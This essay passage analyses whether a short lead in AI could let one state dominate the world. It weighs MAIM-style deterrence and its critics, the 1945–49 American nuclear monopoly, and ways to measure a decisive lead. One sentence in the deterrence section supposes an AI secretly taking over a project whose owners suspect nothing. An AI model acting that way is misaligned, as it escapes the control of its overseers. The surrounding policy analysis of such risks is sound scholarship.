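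Rival states could begin by spying on the project and then secretly sabotage it, for instance by having an insider tamper with a training run. If that failed, they could openly attack data centers or power stations with cyberweapons, and finally bomb them. Any state that considered racing for supremacy would expect this and hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose making the arrangement safer by building data centers far from cities and making clear in advance which projects would provoke an attack. If deterrence works this way, it is a reason to doubt that anyone could dominate the world, because rivals would stop them from getting far enough ahead.

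Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND questioned the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, whereas MAIM would require a government to strike first, perhaps at a nuclear power, because of what a computer program might soon be able to do. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that states might not notice in time that a rival was close to superintelligence, or might attack a harmless project by mistake.

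Suppose a government thinks that losing to a superintelligent rival would be ten times as bad as the war an attack might start. If an attack would certainly work, the government should attack once it puts the chance of losing above 10 percent. But that chance is hard to estimate. METR's researchers had the company's cooperation for 11 weeks and still couldn't say whether progress had barely sped up or nearly tripled. Erdil and Kokotajlo have followed AI for years, and their estimates of the chance that an intelligence explosion is near differ by more than a factor of two. A foreign spy agency would need a more precise estimate, and would then have to persuade a head of government to risk war over it.

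Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never required perfect information or exact red lines. Nuclear powers have lived with vague ones for decades. A leader who isn't sure where the line is may stop well short of it, so uncertainty can help deterrence as well as harm it. Uncertainty helps less when a company or government doesn't realize how close it is to the line, and it can't deter an AI from taking over a project whose owners suspect nothing.

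An attack also has to do enough damage. Bombing a data center destroys chips that take a long time to replace, but the staff's knowledge and copies of the models would probably survive elsewhere. If the leader is six months ahead and an attack delays it by four, it is still two months ahead. The attacker would have to keep attacking an opponent that now expected it and might have better AI for defending its networks. Deterrence is therefore strongest while the lead is small.

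The threats also have to be mutual. A country that could sabotage everyone else's AI while protecting its own would be close to domination, even if it never built a superintelligence.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. For those 49 months, only the United States could make the bomb. That lead was much longer than any measured in AI, but the United States still didn't stop the Soviet Union, the rival it worried about most, from building its own.

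One reason was that the Americans had very few bombs. The historian David Alan Rosenberg, in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), counted 13 in mid-1947 and 50 a year later. None was ready to use, since a team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble each one, and only about 30 bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a committee under the Air Force general Hubert Harmon studied what would happen if 133 bombs hit 70 Soviet cities. It expected 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry. It didn't expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and it thought Soviet troops could still advance into Western Europe.

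By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand nuclear bombs, but the Soviet Union had some too. The Soviet Union had copied the invention before the Americans could turn it into a force that might have won a war. A lead in AI could fail in the same way if the leader had to build factories or missile defenses before it could disarm anyone. The lead would be more useful if the decisive weapon were software, which the leader could copy onto a million machines in a day.

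American leaders were also unwilling to use the bombs they had, and the preventive war that von Neumann and a few officials favored never became policy. In April 1950 a major review of American strategy, NSC-68, rejected the idea because such a war would be repugnant to many Americans and might not succeed. The difference between these reasons matters for AI. If the bombs would not have been enough, the monopoly is an example of a large technological lead that was not decisive. Otherwise, it was only an option that American leaders didn't use. Harmon's findings suggest that, for most of the period, the bombs would not have been enough, but they don't settle whether a government that had wanted supremacy from 1945, and had built bombs as fast as it could, might have achieved it.

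The American nuclear monopoly also shows that secrecy and control of a key material can both fail. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, gave its design to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had tried to buy up the world's supply of high-grade uranium ore and thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. But the Soviet Union found uranium in Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia. On September 20, 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

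The supply of advanced chips is easier to restrict than the supply of uranium, because making the chips requires ASML's machines, which a country can't replace by finding a new deposit. But it would be just as easy today to underestimate a rival's progress, as the CIA did with the Soviet bomb. A leading country that believes its rivals are four years behind may relax, and one that doesn't know how close they are may strike early.

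### Measuring whether a lead is decisive

Whether a six-month lead is large enough depends on how long the leader needs to turn better AI into the means of stopping everyone else. If that takes less time than its rivals need to get equally good AI, the leader can finish before any of them has comparable tools. If breaking into its rivals' computers would be enough and takes two months, a six-month lead may be plenty. If the leader needs robot factories that take two years to build, its rivals will have equally good AI for the last 18 months. They might still be too late if they only start building then, or if the leader has bought up the machines they need.

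Measuring L would require companies to publish when each internal model first reached a given score. If the same company stayed a year or more ahead through several generations of models, including unreleased ones, Hanson's objection would look much weaker. Present data can't rule out such a lead, but the public gaps have lasted months and have sometimes closed. A growing lead would be more worrying if it belonged to the company whose AI did the most research, since that would suggest that the AI's research was producing AI that was better at research.

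The speed at which methods spread is easier to observe. OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, a similar model, about four months later, in January 2025. Measuring the same interval for later discoveries would show whether copying is speeding up along with invention, as Davidson expected and Kokotajlo doubted. Companies now hide more of their methods, so the intervals may lengthen even if the ideas are no harder. If no competitor had reproduced a discovery after two years, that would be strong evidence that domination is possible, particularly if competitors knew the discovery existed and had enough chips to try.

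The balance between attack and defense is the hardest to measure, because it differs from one weapon to another. In cybersecurity, one could compare how long defenders take to repair the flaws that AI finds with how long attackers take to exploit them. If repairs usually come first, even when the attacker has better AI, a leader would struggle to disable its rivals with cyberattacks, as Drexler hoped. Disabling nuclear weapons would be harder, since a leader would have to find and disable nearly all of them, including those on submarines, before anybody could fire. No published evidence suggests that AI can do this today. A government that learned how would have good reason to keep it secret, so its rivals might keep trusting their deterrent after it had stopped working.
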